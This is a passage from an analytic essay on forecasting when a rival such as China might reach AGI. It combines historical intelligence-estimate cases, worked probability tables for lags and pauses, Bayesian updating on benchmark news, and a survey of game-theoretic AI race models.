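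Belfield and Ruhl also concede that American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Joining a race can therefore be reasonable even if the race turns out to have been imaginary. A reader, Fredrik Lundberg, replied that there were other ways to stop a German bomb, such as winning the war first or sabotaging the German project. His reply concerns how to respond to a rival and doesn't help estimate how close the rival is.

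These four cases can't show how often such estimates fail, because people remember them for failing. Gordin mentions a success in 1964, when the United States announced a Chinese nuclear test a few weeks before it happened. The joint estimate of September 1961 also largely confirmed an earlier count of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe. The same agencies, with the same interests, had got that count right. Learning whether an institution's stake makes its estimates worse would require comparing many right and wrong estimates. The four cases also aren't independent, since Groves appears in two of them and the CIA in three.

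AI also differs from a weapon. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares it to electricity, which has many uses. Ord notes that companies may matter more than national programmes this time, and that the world isn't close to total war.

For anyone estimating a rival's progress, the most helpful difference from 1948 is that Chinese developers sell or publish their models. American analysts then could not test an unfinished Soviet bomb. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. That is true of demonstrations and announcements, but much less true of a model that outsiders can run on private questions. When companies keep their models to themselves, estimators are closer to the position of the 1948 analysts.

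AGI is harder to forecast than the Soviet bomb in two ways. First, after Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and the Americans knew exactly how to make one. Nobody knows whether AGI is possible or how to make it, although a follower would learn that it was possible once the leader had built it. Second, there is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. Weapons can raise the same problem. Ord dates the first American fusion bomb to 1952 and the Soviet one to 1953, a lag of one year. But most of the energy in the 1953 Soviet test came from fission, and the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955, which would make the lag three years.

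## Calculating the probability

A rival's AGI date is T + L, where T is the leader's date and L is the rival's lag. The example below calculates this date using the United States and China. Its numbers are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States has a 35% chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2030, and that the chance rises by 10 percentage points a year around then. These figures put AGI later than the Metaculus forecast does, and much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do.

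Suppose also that China has a 10% chance of reaching AGI three months before the United States, a 60% chance of reaching it eight months after, and a 30% chance 24 months after. Eight months is the lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For now, assume that the lag doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

If China is eight months behind, it will have AGI by the end of 2030 only if the United States has it by the end of April 2030. The chance of that is 35 − 10 × 8/12, or 28.3%. The other two lags work the same way:

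| China's lag | Chance of that lag | The US must have AGI by | Chance that it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 months | 10% | End of March 2031 | 37.5% | 3.75% |
| 8 months | 60% | End of April 2030 | 28.3% | 17% |
| 24 months | 30% | End of 2028 | 15% | 4.5% |

The products add up to about 25%, which is China's chance of having AGI by the end of 2030. Its chance of being first is 10%, because only the first row has a negative lag.

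The 10% assumes that somebody builds AGI eventually. If the chance of that is 80%, China's chance of being first is 8%. Its chance of being first *and* having AGI by the end of 2030 is the product in the first row, about 4%. So a person with the same beliefs throughout could give China's chance of "reaching AGI" as 25%, 10% or 4%, depending on the question.

### Which inputs matter

| Change to the example | China has AGI by the end of 2030 | China is first |
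|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% |
| Slower AGI: 7% by the end of 2030, rising 2 points a year | 5% | 10% |
| Middle lag of 14 months instead of 8 | 22% | 10% |
| Chance of a negative lag doubled to 20%, middle lag cut to 50% | 26% | 20% |

The probability that a rival reaches AGI by 2030 depends mostly on the AGI forecast. An analyst who can't choose between the two forecasts and weights them equally gets 15%. The rival's chance of being first depends only on the probability that its lag is negative.

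When the AGI forecast rises steadily, the lag affects the 2030 answer only through its average, which is 11.7 months in the original example. Each extra month of average lag lowers the answer by 10/12, or about 0.8, of a percentage point. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". A month changes the 2030 answer by less than one point, but it can matter much more if the United States is thinking of pausing.

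Tom's Hardware warned in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Raising the middle lag from eight months to nine in the same calculation would lower the 2030 probability by only half a percentage point.

The 14-month lag would matter more. It is the longest in Epoch AI's data and close to an estimate of how far behind China would be if it couldn't learn from American models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute implies a 13-month lead, and that China recovers about half of that lead through distillation. The article is a second-hand source, but the 13-month figure is easy to check. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the formula from the chapter on chips gives 12.3 months. The effect of distillation is harder to check,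 since better Chinese methods could also explain why China is less far behind than its compute implies.

Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, argues that action against smuggling and distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lag in the example were 12 months instead of eight, China's chance of having AGI by the end of 2030 would be 23%, and if it were 24 months, 17%. China's chance of being first would stay at 10% in both cases unless the measures also made a negative lag less likely, for instance by preventing theft.

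That 10% is the hardest input to defend. Epoch measured lags of four to 14 months, so its data include no case of China leading. To lead, China would probably need a new method, a theft close to AGI or a long American halt, and past trends don't show how likely those are. Justin Lin's estimate and the Metaculus forecast both put the chance of a Chinese lead below 20%, which is consistent with 10% but also with 2%.

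Using only the most likely lag, eight months, gives 28% for the 2030 question, which is close to the full answer. But it also implies that China has no chance of being first, so a single best guess for the lag can't be used to estimate who will get there first.

### Adding a pause

If every American developer pauses for 12 months before reaching AGI and China carries on at the same pace, China is first whenever its lag would have been under 12 months. That covers the first two rows of the example, so China's chance of being first rises from 10% to 70%.

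If the pause also delays China by six months, because China has less to learn from, China gains only six months on the United States. If it was eight months behind before the pause, it is still two months behind afterward, and its chance of being first stays at 10%. Its chance of having AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 25% to 20%.

The jump from 10% to 70% is partly a result of giving the middle lag a single value. Suppose it could instead be anything from four to 12 months, with every length equally likely. The average is still eight months, so the 2030 answer is unchanged, but the effect of a pause becomes more gradual:

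| Length of US pause | China first, if its pace is unaffected | China first, if half the delay passes on to it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 10% |
| 6 months | 25% | 10% |
| 9 months | 48% | 14% |
| 12 months | 70% | 25% |

With the more realistic spread of lags, a 12-month pause raises China's chance of being first to 25%, even if the pause also delays China by six months. A three-month pause makes no difference under either assumption, because the example has no lags between zero and three months.

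It is therefore worth debating how much an American slowdown would also delay China. 80,000 Hours maintains that China couldn't keep up without American help, which suggests that much of the delay would carry over. Qian adds that a slowdown wouldn't supply the advanced chips China lacks. But China would have a year to keep learning from models that American developers had already released. Six months is a reasonable guess for China's delay, but no one has measured it.

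### A rival company

An American company's nearest rival may be another American company two months behind. If the first company has the same 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, the rival's chance is 35 − 10 × 2/12, or about 33%.

The lead among American companies has changed hands about five times in 21 months, so it is unrealistic to assume a fixed lag of two months, under which the rival could never be first. Suppose instead that the rival is equally likely to finish four months ahead, two months behind or eight months behind. The average lag is still two months and the 2030 answer is still 33%, but the rival now has a one-in-three chance of being first. If the first company paused alone for three months and the rival kept its pace, that chance would rise to two in three.

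### When the date and the lag are connected

The example assumed that China's lag is the same whether AGI comes early or late. This is doubtful, because a late AGI would give China more time to make its own chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts an American victory but says that China would be in a strong position if AI's rapid self-improvement didn't begin until the 2030s. It adds that strictly enforced sanctions, extended to key equipment and components, could keep China from becoming self-sufficient in chips until the late 2030s.

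To include this, suppose China has a 5% chance of being first if the United States reaches AGI by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance if it takes longer. China's overall chance of being first is then

0.35 × 5% + 0.65 × 20% ≈ 15%

Moving the 5% from the negative lag to the 24-month lag in the early case lowers the 2030 answer by less than a percentage point. Nearly all of China's chance of being first now comes from cases where AGI arrives after 2030. So someone who expects AGI in 2028 should give a different answer about who will be first than someone who expects it in 2040, even if they agree about everything China is doing today.

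Early AGI could instead go with a short lag between the leader and its followers. If AGI comes early because it is easy to build, followers would also need less time and fewer chips to build it. The chip argument is probably stronger on the question of who builds AGI first, because a short lag still leaves China second.

### Updating on news

Each new Chinese model brings claims that the gap has closed. Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much such news should change a belief. The odds that the belief is true after the news equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

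Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China is less than three months behind. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A Chinese model then does very well on a public leaderboard. The analyst expects such a result 80% of the time if the gap is that small and 40% of the time if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of about 33%.

Next, the same model does badly on a held-out test. The analyst expects such a result 20% of the time if the gap is small and 80% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 1/4. The odds fall to 0.125, and the belief to 11%. The order of the results doesn't affect the final estimate.

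Kimi K3 produced both kinds of evidence in July 2026. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. K3's result was also weak in the British and American cybersecurity test a week after its release. If that result were independent of the mathematics result and had the same ratio, it would lower the probability from 11% to 3%. But both results could have the same cause, such as Moonshot tuning K3 to popular benchmarks, so the right figure is between 3% and 11%.

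In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This should only slightly raise the probability that the gap is under three months. Bloomberg Intelligence had given the same figure in September, so it may not be new evidence. A Chinese state newspaper would also want to report a small gap even if other tests showed a larger one. If the article was 1.2 times as likely to appear with a gap of under three months as with a longer one, it would raise the probability from 11% to 13%.

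These updates matter much more for some questions than for others. Suppose the middle lag in the example should be two months instead of eight if today's gap is under three months. Raising the probability of such a small gap from 11% to 33% then increases China's chance of having AGI by the end of 2030 by less than one percentage point. But it increases China's chance of overtaking during a three-month American pause from 17% to 30%, if the pause doesn't affect China's pace. A leaderboard result can therefore be a good reason to reconsider a pause even though it is a poor reason to revise the date.

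### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Several researchers have used game theory to study what happens when competitors act on such estimates. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. Each team also has a level of enmity, e, towards the others. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

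If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains by taking more risk to win. With e at 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. In this model, a close rival increases the danger by pushing the leader to drop precautions.

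Knowing more can also make things worse. For two teams with e at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues note that the last two can swap places when enmity is low. The model leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins.

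Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is low, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does. When m is high, states that learn they are close cut safety to win, and public knowledge makes it more dangerous. In their main example the switch comes at an m of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

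They argue that m rises as people become more certain about how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 they had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how much time it still needed. If AI follows the same course, publishing accurate estimates of the gap would reduce the danger now but might increase it shortly before AGI.

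Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into speed and too little into safety. They cite the missile gap and suggest that credible figures on Soviet missiles might have prevented the rapid American build-up that followed. They chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

A survey of earlier work includes a model in which a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This conflicts with the simple rule that close races are the most dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

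In other models, the choice is between racing and pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that could build superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider the harm of a catastrophe very large compared with the benefit of winning. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases. In some cases, the leader pauses and the follower races, which is what Amodei fears. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

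*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it believed the other wouldn't, so its choice depends on that belief. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If p is the chance that the rival races, the expected payoff is 4(1 − p) from holding back and 3 − 2p from racing, so holding back is better when p is below 50%. Revising p from 10% to 30% therefore wouldn't change the decision, though revising it from 45% to 55% would. The chance that the rival tries to build superintelligence can be high even if it has only a 10% chance of building it first, and p measures the chance that it tries.

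In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model whether two competing firms could stop racing without outside enforcement. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each takes long enough to find out, both may race until disaster, and they always do when trust is low, meaning that each firm thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

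In a second model, the firms can pause and restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint is harder to sustain when firms keep new capabilities hidden until release, because a firm that stops cooperating can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A long wait between finishing an AI model and releasing it would therefore make a mutual slowdown less stable.

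### How to state an estimate

A usable estimate should include:

- who is making it, and who the rival is
- a definition of AGI, and whether a stolen copy counts
- a deadline, if the question is about a date
- the leader's chance of reaching AGI by then, and the month of the forecast behind it
- a range for the lag at AGI, with a stated chance that it is negative
- whether the lag depends on the date
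- how much of any pause would pass on to the rival

For the worked example, a short version might be "If the United States doesn't slow down, China has a 25% chance of building its own AGI by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of building it first." A full version would add the definition of AGI and the inputs.

It also helps to say in advance which observations would change the estimate:

| Observation | Input it should change | Answer it affects most |
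|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads on private tests of long tasks | Chance of a negative lag | Who is first |
| Someone steals an American model close to AGI | Chance of a negative lag | Who is first |
| Time horizons stop growing, or double even faster | Date of AGI | Whether China has AGI by 2030 |
| Chinese memory production far exceeds Epoch's forecast | Lag if AGI comes late | Who is first after 2030 |
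| China slows sharply when it loses rented chips and access to American models | Lag, and the share of a pause that passes on | Whether a pause is safe |

A Chinese lead on private tests of long tasks would be the most informative result ordinary testing could produce. If such a lead were five times as likely when China will be first to AGI as when it won't, seeing it would raise China's chance of being first from 10% to 36%. It would raise China's chance of having AGI by the end of 2030 only from 25% to 29%.
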